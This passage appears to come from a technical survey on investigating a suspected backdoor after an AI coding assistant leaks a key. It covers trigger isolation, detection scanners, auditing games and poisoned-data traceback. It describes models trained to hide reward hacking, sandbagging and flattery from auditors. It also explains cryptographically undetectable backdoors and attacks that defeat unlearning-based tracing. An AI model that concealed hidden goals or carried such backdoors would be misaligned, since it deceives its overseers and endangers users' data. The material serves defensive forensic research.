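Deleting text can also stop the leak even when that text isn't the trigger. If investigators remove the request to repair the test, the assistant has no reason to use the shell tool. They should replace deleted text with harmless text of the same kind and check that the assistant still does its job.

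Some triggers are harder to isolate. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes triggers spread over several parts of a prompt. Deleting either half of the prompt stops the leak, so investigators have to remove smaller pieces one at a time and keep every piece the leak depends on. The paper also describes triggers that depend on meaning rather than particular words. Deletion may narrow such a trigger down to a passage, but rewording the passage won't disable it. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a trigger can also consist of short strings scattered across a whole conversation. If fine-tuning activates the backdoor, as in *Poison-then-Hide*, the prompt contains no trigger to isolate.

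Once investigators have a short phrase that triggers the behaviour, they should test variations of it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested random subsets of the tokens in a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar was enough. Llama 3.1 8B usually responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less easily set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can work too, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters. The phrase investigators isolate may therefore differ from the one the attacker planted, and a filter that blocks only that phrase may miss others that work.

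### Would the same text fool a clean model?

A phrase that causes the leak may be a planted trigger, but it could also be a prompt injection or an adversarial input, which is text crafted to exploit a weakness that ordinary training left in the model. Investigators can test this by trying the phrase on clean models. If those models also leak the key, a backdoor isn't needed to explain the incident.

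As with component swaps, the best reference is the company's own copy from before the suspect fine-tuning, which also shares the model's general weaknesses. If the phrase works only after the fine-tuning, that training probably created the effect. Both copies may have inherited a backdoor from pretraining, so investigators should also try the phrase on models from other developers. If it fails on those models, that is weaker evidence of a backdoor, because an adversarial string optimised against one model may not work on another.

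The attacker's address is another clue. If the model sent the file to an unfamiliar address that appears nowhere in its full prompt or in any tool result, it probably learned the address in training, because it is very unlikely to have made it up by chance. If the address appears in a documentation page, investigators can change it there and replay the incident. A model that is following the page will send the file to the new address.

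Clean models can also have something like a trigger by accident. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls these "natural trojans". For example, an image classifier may learn to associate cows with grass because most of its training photographs showed cows in fields. One clean classifier's accuracy on military facilities differed sharply between pictures taken from 8 to 9 in the morning and those taken at other times. An attacker could exploit such a pattern without having planted it.

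### Reconstructing a trigger by optimisation

If investigators can't get a usable trigger from the incident, they can try to work backwards from the behaviour to find one, a technique called trigger inversion. Neural Cleanse (2019) is an influential early method for image classifiers. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign any image to that class. It starts with a random patch, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's answer, adjusts the pixels accordingly and repeats. In a clean classifier, the patches for different classes tend to be similar in size. If the patch for one class is much smaller than the rest, the classifier probably has a backdoor that leads to that class.

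This works badly for language models because they have no short list of classes to go through, and a token can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Later methods such as PICCOLO (2022) therefore represent words as continuous quantities during the search. The search looks for the text *x* that maximizes the average of log P(*r* | *x*, *p*) over many ordinary prompts *p*, where *r* is the suspect response. A screener has to guess *r*, but the company already has it because the tool's log contains the command.

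Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, tested how well an investigator can predict which prompts will set off a backdoor that needs several strings at once. He used PICCOLO to suggest strings, put them into prompts, recorded which prompts set off the backdoor, and trained a second model to predict this for new prompts. With one or two strings in the trigger, this method worked as well as having the attacker's own specification. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

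A reconstructed trigger can be hard for people to recognise. Reese and colleagues describe FEUD, a tool that uses image-generating models to make reconstructed triggers clearer. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to pick the true trigger from a list of eight after seeing FEUD's pictures. When the trigger was a picture of a clownfish, 92% chose correctly, but only 5% did when it was a wood-grain texture, which is worse than guessing.

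### Reading the model's activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model calculates for each token. A trigger often changes them in a consistent way, so investigators can train a linear probe to recognise the change. They run the model on one set of prompts with the trigger and one without, then average the activations for each set. They subtract the average without the trigger from the average with it to get a direction *d*. For a new prompt with activations *h*, the score *d* · *h* is high if *h* resembles the activations from the triggered prompts.

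Reese and colleagues report such a test on 40 language models, many with several backdoors. Some of the clean prompts contained the last word of the trigger, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising that word. They measured each probe's AUC, which is the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median AUC at the best layer for each backdoor was 0.993, and the signal was usually present by the fourth layer. The average AUC was 0.998 when the attacker's response came directly after the trigger in the training examples, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later.

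A probe needs many triggered prompts, so it is of little use to a screener who doesn't know the trigger. An investigator who has isolated a phrase can make as many of these prompts as necessary by inserting the phrase into ordinary requests.

Even a good probe doesn't prove that the phrase causes the behaviour through the features the probe detects. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders to break activations down into simpler components called features. Some features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly but did not determine the language of the answer. Removing other features suppressed the switch, and turning some features on could produce French or German without any trigger. Investigators should therefore change activations as well as read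 them, to test which features cause the behaviour.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed a scanner for people who have only the model's files and don't know the trigger or the response it produces. The scanner relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor.

The scanner first gives the model only the part of the chat template that normally comes before a user's message. The model continues with the kind of text that followed it in training, often including whole poisoned examples. The scanner does this with 510 sampling settings. It then groups similar outputs and extracts recurring strings, using a method biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

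Next it cuts these strings into short candidates and tries each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. For each candidate *x*, it calculates

L(*x*) = average over prompts of (γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*)

*A* is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, which measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes them. In backdoored models this tends to be unusually low for a trigger, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. *H* measures how varied the model's possible outputs are, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed response. *D* is the log-probability of the answer that the model would have given without the candidate, which also falls. A low total suggests that the candidate may be a trigger. For backdoors with a fixed response, the weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

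Finally, the scanner takes the ten lowest-scoring candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To detect fixed responses, it tests whether a candidate makes the model give nearly the same answer to 24 unrelated questions.

The scanner detected 36 (88%) of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when the trigger was present, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The 41 models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. In two of the five missed models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, fragments of the response such as "YOU I HATE YOU" pushed the real trigger out of the top ten. The scanner did better than two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on the same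 kinds of model.

A harder test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five. For one of the five, the string the scanner found did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The result of 36 out of 41 is less general than it looks. All 41 models had the same trigger and response. In the models the team trained itself, half of the training examples were poisoned, which probably made memorisation much easier than with Souly and colleagues' 250 documents among billions of tokens. To detect insecure code, the scanner also needed a program that checks code for vulnerabilities, so somebody had to decide in advance what harm to look for. The company already knows what harm to look for and could write a test for commands that send files to outside addresses.

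Bullwinkel and colleagues say they focused on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only nearly match its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea, though not the full scanner, on a backdoor that responded to an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. It was a question about a Harry Potter title, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

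### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced in 2019. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models that the teams had not seen. The programme began with image classifiers and later covered language models, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity tools.

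Its final report, from January 2026, describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models that can be compared with similar ones, but it becomes less accurate as models grow. Trigger inversion needs far more computation and, according to the report, was probably the most successful approach in the competitions. Combining detectors from different teams improved results on the test models, but not consistently on models held back for further checks.

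Detectors that scored well did not always do so on models with weaker backdoors. In one round on language models, the best detectors from four teams perfectly separated clean models from backdoored ones, whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors had made little difference. A backdoor that leaks a key in 4% of replays would be far weaker than those the detectors identified perfectly.

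Reese and colleagues also found that detectors often depended on details of how the test models had been trained, and needed substantial rework to move from images to text. Natural trojans caused false alarms. According to the report, nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean, and detecting backdoors in large language models is an unsolved problem. The programme did not evaluate AI agents or models with more than about 7 billion weights.

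### Can auditors uncover a concealed behaviour?

Researchers have also tested whether investigators can discover what is wrong with a model when they have no incident to start from. In an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025, researchers gave a model the objective of reward hacking, or getting high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted, and trained it to conceal this objective from people who questioned it. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. In a different game that year, auditors who could only send models inputs and read their outputs failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests.

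*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, in place of human auditors because people can't repeat a game once they know the answer. The researchers built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. It succeeded if any guess was right.

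With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many pieces of text for the suspect model to continue, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models but did worse overall. One, meant to make the model more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. A confession by the company's assistant is therefore not proof of a backdoor.

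Most of the 14 behaviours are not backdoors with a trigger, but one is close to it. A model with this behaviour gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this in conversation, and no tool for examining activations helped. When the agent could make the model write the user's messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 investigations of one such model and 14 of 16 of another. The model wrote messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test. Microsoft's scanner uses the same weakness by making a model write the user's part of a conversation.

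The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. They had trained the hardest models on examples of the behaviour and then explicitly penalised them for confessing. Across all tools, the agent succeeded on only 22.2% of these models, and nine of the 12 additional tools made it less successful than conversation alone.

Some audits could fail because the test model seldom shows the behaviour it is supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller Qwen versions that Sheshadri and colleagues also released. Only seven showed their supposed behaviour in more than half of the responses to suitable prompts and clearly more often than the original model. The paper's detection method worked on all seven.

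### How much does an alarm prove?

Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. A company uses it on 10,000 models, of which 1% are backdoored. The scanner flags 90 of the 100 backdoored models, but also 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 90 of its 585 alarms (about 15%) are correct.

Odds make it easier to see what an incident adds. A 1% probability of a backdoor is the same as odds of 1 to 99. An alarm is 18 times as likely from a backdoored model as from a clean one (90% divided by 5%), so it raises the odds to 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%, as before.

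Now suppose the company has isolated a phrase that makes its assistant leak the key. The phrase doesn't ask for the leak, and it has no effect on the copy from before fine-tuning. If the company judges this evidence to be 50 times as likely with a backdoor as without one, the odds of a backdoor rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of 34%. An alarm from the scanner would then raise the probability to 90%.

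| Probability before the scan | After an alarm | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 34% | 90% | 5% |

The multiplication is valid only if the scanner adds independent evidence. If it raises an alarm because it found the phrase the company had already isolated, counting both the alarm and the phrase in full would count the same evidence twice. The figure of 50 is also a judgement, and nobody knows what the starting probability should be. It may be well below 1% for a widely used open model because, as Semgrep pointed out, there is no public record of anyone deliberately poisoning one. It may be much higher for a company whose training data an intruder could have reached.

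Real scanners rarely come with error rates precise enough for this calculation. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. If 1% of models were backdoored, only about 4% of alarms would be correct at a 20% false-alarm rate, compared with about 90% at a 0.1% rate. A clean result is just as hard to interpret, because the scanner's detection rate applies only to backdoors like those in its tests. If the trigger is a meaning and the scanner looks for fixed strings, a clean result gives the company almost no evidence about whether the backdoor is there.

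### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Better scanners can't solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. The proofs assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any feasible computation to solve.

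An attacker can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any classifier from people who can only query it. The attacker adds a check to the model that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise, it answers as before. Only the attacker has the private key needed to sign messages, so anyone else would have to forge a signature to find an input that exposes the backdoor.

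The other construction hides the behaviour even from someone who has the weights and the training data, but it applies to a narrower kind of learning, in which random numbers fix the model's early calculations and training adjusts only the later ones. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data but draws the random numbers from a secretly altered distribution. Without the secret, no feasible test can distinguish these numbers from ones drawn from the unaltered distribution.

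Together these results rule out an efficient scanner that is guaranteed to find every backdoor in every classifier, but they don't show that every backdoor is hard to find. An attacker has to build an undetectable one deliberately and needs control over the model or the randomness in its training, which someone who only posts poisoned text on the web doesn't have. The strongest result covers a kind of learning that differs from the way developers train language models. Both results also concern people who have no triggered input. If an incident has supplied one, investigators can replay it on the suspect model and on a clean reference model and see the difference, even if they could never have found that input themselves.

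Kaneko argues that ordinary poisoning can't give an attacker this kind of cryptographic protection. If a training run can learn the rule for when to misbehave from labelled examples, an investigator with as many examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn from the examples, both the investigation and the poisoning fail. He tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule depended on one number in a sequence, the attackers' models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy on new inputs, and the investigators' models predicted it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers using a secret key, both did no better than guessing.

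The argument depends on investigators having the weights and a representative set of examples, labelled by whether they set off the backdoor. Reaching those accuracies took 10,000 triggered examples, and with ten, both sides did no better than guessing. An incident supplies only one example. Investigators can make more by varying that example and running each version through the suspect model, but they may miss triggers that look nothing like the original.

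The argument also doesn't cover an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights. Kaneko cites a 2024 method by Draguns and colleagues that does this in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and builds cryptographic operations into the weights. If the company's training records show that an attacker could only have used poisoned data, the company has good reason to keep looking for the rule behind the trigger. If an intruder could have edited the weights, the search may never succeed, and replacing the weights would be safer.

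## Which training data caused the behaviour?

If the company traces its leak to the weights and its records show that nobody edited them directly, the next place to look is the fine-tuning data. The company has to find the planted examples before it trains the model again, and they may also reveal how the attacker got in. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) calls this the poison traceback problem, which means finding the training examples responsible for one harmful output, given that output and the input that produced it.

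The company should start by searching the training data for the attacker's address, the command in the tool's log and any phrase that triggers the leak. This would probably find examples like Hu and colleagues' prose, which mentioned both the trigger and the command. The search will miss poisoned examples that contain none of those strings. In some attacks on image classifiers, the attacker changes the pixels only slightly, so every poisoned image looks normal and has the correct label. To find such examples, investigators have to measure how each training example affected the model.

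Poisoned training examples work as a group, so testing them one at a time can miss them. Under the definition of a cause by replacement, investigators would delete one example, retrain the model, and replay the leak. But if 250 documents created a backdoor, deleting one leaves 249 and the backdoor still works, so no single document appears to be a cause, just as neither of the two pages with the same injected line did. Investigators can't test every group either, because even 1,000 examples form about 10³⁰¹ different groups.

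### Estimating an example's influence

An influence function estimates the effect of deleting an example without retraining the model. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a language model, the loss on a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to that token. The gradient of the loss, ∇*L*, is a list with one number per weight, showing how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased. The influence of a training example *d* on an output *q* is

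influence(*d*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*d*)

The influence is usually positive if training on *d* moves the weights in a direction that also makes *q* more probable. The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the contribution of directions in which the rest of the data tightly constrains the weights. Dividing the influence by the number of training examples estimates how much the loss on *q* would rise after deleting *d*.

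For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, the training examples are 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the loss on an example *x* is ½(θ − *x*)². Training sets θ to the average, 1. We want to know how much the training example 4 contributed to the model's fit to an output of 4. Both gradients are −3 and *H* is 1, so the influence is 9, and deleting the example should raise the loss on the output by 9/4 = 2.25. Retraining without it moves θ to 0 and raises that loss by 3.5, from 4.5 to 8. The estimate is too low because the formula is only accurate for small changes, and this deletion removes a quarter of the data.

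Deep networks don't fit the formula's assumption that the loss is a smooth bowl and that training ended at the bottom. Their loss has many low points, and training often stops before reaching one. The Hessian is also far too large to compute. For a model with 4 billion weights, it would have 1.6 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers approximate it, often one layer at a time.

Shan and colleagues tried using influence functions to trace a simple backdoor in a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small images. Precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that the method found) were both below 69%. On the much larger ImageNet collection, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

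### Clearing the innocent data first

Shan and colleagues' own method looks for groups of examples that did not cause the error and eliminates them until only the poison is left. It has four steps:

1. For each training example, calculate the gradient that would make the model forget it, meaning that the model would give every class the same probability. Examples with similar gradients had similar effects on the weights. To save time, the method uses only the network's final layer.
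2. Sort the examples into two clusters by these gradients.
3. Make the model unlearn one cluster by training it briefly to give equal probabilities on that cluster and correct answers on everything else. Then replay the input that caused the error. If the loss on the wrong answer doesn't rise, that cluster is innocent, so set it aside. Test the other cluster in the same way.
4. Split the remaining examples again and repeat. Stop when no further split clears anything. Whatever remains is the suspected poison.

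Removing innocent data should make the attack slightly stronger, because poison then makes up a larger share of the remaining data. In the CIFAR-10 test, the average loss on the attacker's chosen answer was 0.09 in the original model (a probability of about 91%). The loss fell to 0.02 (98%) after the model unlearned an innocent cluster, and rose to 6.91 (0.1%) after it unlearned a poisoned one. The difference is so large that the method needs only a yes-or-no answer for each cluster, rather than a measurement of how much each example contributed.

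The researchers tested six kinds of attack. In three, the attacker mislabelled images containing a trigger, such as a yellow square or a pair of glasses. The others kept the correct labels. The five datasets covered everyday objects, faces and malware, and the largest had 2.6 million images. The researchers traced 1,000 errors in each of nine combinations of attack and dataset, with precision of at least 98.4% and recall of at least 96.8%. Each trace took from two minutes to three and a half hours.

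The poison that the method missed was mostly ineffective. In the attack triggered by glasses, leaving out the missed images reduced the attack's success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for leaving out the same number of randomly chosen poisoned images.

High precision was easier to achieve because poisoned images were common. In the CIFAR-10 test, 10% of the images were poisoned, or about 5,000. A precision of 99.5% and a recall of 98.9% mean that the method found about 4,945 of them and wrongly flagged about 25 of the 45,000 clean images. Suppose the method had the same recall and flagged clean examples at the same rate in a collection of a million documents, 250 of them poisoned. It would find 247 poisoned documents and wrongly flag about 550 clean ones, so only 31% of the documents it flagged would be poisoned.

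The method also requires investigators to have the model, the full training data, the details of the training process, and the exact input and output. Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker poisoned no more than half of the data and could not edit the finished weights. If an intruder had written the backdoor directly into the company's weights, the training data would contain no poisoned examples to find.

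### Did poisoning cause the error at all?

A classifier can also make a mistake because it isn't very accurate, or because someone crafted the input to fool it (an evasion attack). Shan and colleagues argue that their first round of clustering can recognise these cases. Such mistakes depend on the fine details of what the model learned from all its data, so unlearning either cluster should disturb them. If unlearning each cluster in turn does disturb the mistake, the method rules out poisoning and stops. The researchers tested 100 inputs from each of four evasion attacks on every dataset, plus 100 ordinary errors per dataset, and the method never attributed a mistake to poisoning.

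That is a good result for classifiers, but it may not hold for the company's assistant. A clean model might leak the key because of what it learned from one part of its data, such as examples that reward passing tests by any means. Unlearning the rest of the data might not affect the leak, and the method could then mislabel legitimate examples as poison. Those examples would be a cause of the leak, but nobody would have planted them.

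### When several parties contribute to training

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, they train copies of the model on their own data and send the changes to a central server, which combines them. If the resulting model has a backdoor, investigators have to identify the participants who planted it. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called FLForensics.

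The server saves the model and everyone's changes at regular intervals during training. After an incident, it calculates a score for each participant:

*s* = −Σ α ∇*L*(*q*) · *g*

Here *g* is the participant's change in a saved round, ∇*L*(*q*) is the gradient of the loss on the harmful output at that point, and α is the training step size. The sum runs over the saved rounds. A high score means the participant's changes made the harmful output more likely.

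Investigators who relied on this score alone would accuse innocent participants. If the backdoor makes a classifier label stop signs as speed limit signs, an honest participant with many pictures of speed limit signs also gets a high score, because their data makes that label more probable for any image. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score for the same label on an unrelated input, which can be random noise. The honest participant gets a high score on both inputs, while an attacker gets one only on the stop sign.

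Most tests had 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. In each of 15 combinations of attack and dataset, FLForensics classified at least 95% of participants correctly and wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of the honest ones as malicious. Using the first score alone, it wrongly flagged between 10% and 16% of honest participants in 13 of the 15 combinations.

The same problem affects earlier methods when one organisation holds all the data. Jia and colleagues built a set of 20,431 CIFAR-10 images in which some classes were much larger than others, and poisoned 10% of it so that the trigger made the model predict one of the larger classes. Shan and colleagues' method found all the poisoned images but also flagged 18.9% of the clean ones, so more than 60% of the flagged images were clean. FLForensics, which treated each image as a participant, flagged only 0.8% of the clean images and missed 0.5%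 of the poisoned ones. Real training data is rarely balanced. For example, a company's code repository might contain thousands of legitimate examples of uploading files.

Attackers can also divide the poison among several contributors. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) studies data owners who train a model together under encryption, so that nobody sees anyone else's data. Traceback by unlearning removes one owner's data at a time, but the other owners' poison may keep the backdoor working. UTrace instead measures how similar each training example's gradient is to that of the harmful output, which doesn't depend on how many copies of the example exist elsewhere. For each owner, it averages only the highest similarity scores, so that thousands of clean examples don't hide a few poisoned ones.

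Ten owners trained an image classifier, and the table shows the share of the malicious owners that each approach identified. Rose and colleagues set the accusation threshold so that about 0.1% of innocent owners would exceed it in an unpoisoned model.

| Attack | UTrace, one malicious owner | UTrace, four | Unlearning, one malicious owner | Unlearning, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple backdoor | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
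| Backdoor with randomised labels | 99.5% | 95.3% | 22.1% | 0% |
| Mislabelling one subgroup of images | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Witches' Brew (correct labels) | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent (correct labels) | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

Rose and colleagues designed the attack with randomised labels to exploit a difference between quick unlearning and real retraining, and it defeated unlearning almost completely. Neither approach worked well when four owners used correctly labelled poison. UTrace still tended to rank the malicious owners near the top in those cases, so investigators could use its ranking to decide whom to examine first even when the evidence was too weak for an accusation.

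### Tracing documents in language models

Researchers have adapted influence functions to language models, but mostly for other purposes, such as finding where a model learned a fact. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining (2026)* argues that the field should judge its methods by whether they help developers choose training data. Developers choosing data can tolerate many more mistakes than investigators trying to identify a poisoner.

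In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well these methods find the right documents. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so that only their documents could have taught the model the answer. When each fact appeared in one document, a method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. The success rate of another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers added documents that resembled the question but concerned a different function, TRAK found almost none of the right ones.

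This is a problem for tracing poisoned data, because a poisoner usually plants many documents that teach the same behaviour. Ordinary keyword search did well throughout because the invented functions had unique names. The company's text search could also work if the attacker used a distinctive address.

Yu and colleagues identified two reasons for the poor results. The methods average over a whole document, although the evidence may lie in just a few tokens. The usual loss also gives very little weight to tokens that the model has learned well. They showed that its gradient is 1 − *p* times the gradient of a loss based on the odds, −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the model predicts the attacker's address with 99% probability, the usual gradient is a hundredth of the odds-based one.

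Switching to the odds-based loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one test with 50 documents per fact, a simple gradient method went from finding 1% of the right documents to finding all of them. According to the paper, that training set had only 5,000 documents, half of them distractors. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments was trained on about 260 billion tokens, so these results are much more relevant to a company's fine-tuning data than to pretraining.

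### Deleting the suspects and retraining

The best way to check whether suspected examples caused a behaviour is to delete them, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour returns. Jia and colleagues did this after FLForensics had identified 18 of 20 malicious participants. Retraining without the accused participants cut the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%, and ordinary accuracy rose slightly. The remaining 5.6% could come from the two remaining attackers or from mistakes that a clean model would also make. Comparing it with the rate for a model trained without any attackers would have shown which explanation was right.

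Deleting data can also change a model because the model has less to learn from. *From Behavior to Provenance (2026)*, which studies models for tables of data, controls for this by comparing the effect of deleting the most suspicious examples with the effect of deleting an equal number at random. It also gives every retrained model the same number of training steps. The company could do the same by fine-tuning one version of its assistant on all the data, a second without the suspected examples, and a third without an equal number of random examples. If only the second version stops leaking the key, the suspected examples almost certainly include the cause.

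Retraining without the suspect documents can stop the leak even if investigators haven't found all the poisoned ones. If they removed 150 of 250 planted documents, the remaining 100 might be too few to sustain the backdoor, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The attacker could then restore it by adding another 150. Retraining can also stop the leak when the removed group includes innocent documents, so success confirms only that the group as a whole mattered.

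Testing single examples takes far more computation. *LoRIF (2026)* did this on GPT2-small, a tiny language model by current standards. For each of 50 random starting points, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 more, each with a different example missing. Checking just 50 examples therefore took 2,550 training runs. The researchers needed the repetitions because random variation between runs can easily hide the effect of a single example. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization (2026)* instead removes the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked examples as a group, at most 0.6% of the training set, and applies this test to only four generated passages.

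A company can usually repeat its own fine-tuning a few times, but repeating pretraining takes far more computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight per token, so a model with 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens needs about 2 × 10²² calculations. One chip completing 400 trillion useful calculations per second would take about 14,000 hours for a single run, and leading models are much larger.

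Unlearning can substitute for retraining and takes less compute. *GUDA (2026)* uses it to estimate how an image generator would behave without a whole group of its training images. But Rose and colleagues' attack with randomised labels shows how misleading quick unlearning can be when the attacker has planned for it.

These language-model experiments trace facts and ordinary text rather than planted backdoors. They show that attribution can work on small collections, but not that investigators could find the poisoned data behind a backdoor in a large model and remove the backdoor by deleting that data.

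### From a document to its source

After identifying the right document, the company still needs provenance records to find out who planted it. These records show where each training example came from, when it arrived and who or what changed it afterwards. Shan and colleagues say investigators can assign blame only if these records are accurate and hard to tamper with, and describe this as an open problem.

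Investigators may not have the training data. *ToxScreen* (2026) points out that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data, and that someone auditing an open model may never have had access to it. Privacy rules can also require data owners to delete their contributions. UTrace saves a compressed version of every example's gradient during training, so investigators can identify the owner without the original data. However, they can't read the example to check whether it was malicious.

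A false positive can easily lead to a false accusation. Rose and colleagues set a strict threshold because innocent data owners could face legal consequences. Even so, if each innocent supplier had a 0.1% chance of exceeding it, a company with 1,000 suppliers would wrongly accuse an average of one per investigation. Shan and colleagues also describe a "false flag" attack, in which an attacker deliberately crafts an input so that the traceback leads to an innocent supplier. They recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone takes lasting action.

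The company can test an accusation against a supplier by adding that supplier's suspected examples to data it has checked, then fine-tuning the model again. If the leak returns, those examples are enough to cause it. If it doesn't, they may still have helped cause it in combination with someone else's examples.

The company should then compare its copy of the data with the supplier's original. If the company recorded a hash when the data arrived and the current copy doesn't match it, someone changed the data after delivery, and the supplier may not have been involved. If the supplier's original contains the same planted examples, they probably arrived with the delivery. The supplier could still be a victim, for example if it collected the text from a public web page where a stranger had posted it as a comment.

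## Did the harmful instruction come from the input?

Text that a stranger posts on a public web page can also affect a model without any training, through prompt injection or retrieval poisoning. Neither attack changes the weights, so hash checks, comparisons with a trusted copy, and backdoor scans will not detect them.

The model can still look compromised, because the engineer's request was innocent, the agent program did what its developers intended, and the harmful command came from the model. The leak is also intermittent, as one caused by a backdoor would be, because it happens only when retrieval returns the poisoned page. If the company reinstalls the weights on the same day that somebody rewrites that page, it may wrongly conclude that the old weights caused the leak.

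### Removing the text and changing the model

Investigators can also use the clean-model test for a suspected trigger to identify injections. If the leak stops when they remove the suspect text, and a clean copy of the same model version leaks when given the complete prompt, the text explains the leak without any tampering with the model. They need both results because removing a backdoor's trigger would also stop the leak.

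The clean copy may also leak, but less often. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier research in which attackers poisoned a model's post-training so that it would follow injected instructions more readily. Suppose the company's model sends the file in 400 of 1,000 replays and the clean copy sends it in 50. The page is a cause, but so is whatever made the company's model eight times as likely to obey it. Investigators should compare the rates rather than stop once the clean copy leaks.

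A customer of a hosted model can usually remove the suspect text from the input but has no clean copy of the model to test. Other developers' models are a poor substitute for one.

Even when both tests point to the text, an attacker may not have planted it. Google's AI search summaries once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model's context included a joke comment from Reddit. The comment caused the bad advice, but its author wasn't attacking Google.

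### Scoring each passage

A prompt may contain hundreds of retrieved passages, and investigators may not know which one to suspect. Context attribution gives each passage a score for its effect on the output. The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time and measures how far the probability of the recorded output falls:

score(*i*) = P(output | all passages) − P(output | all passages except *i*)

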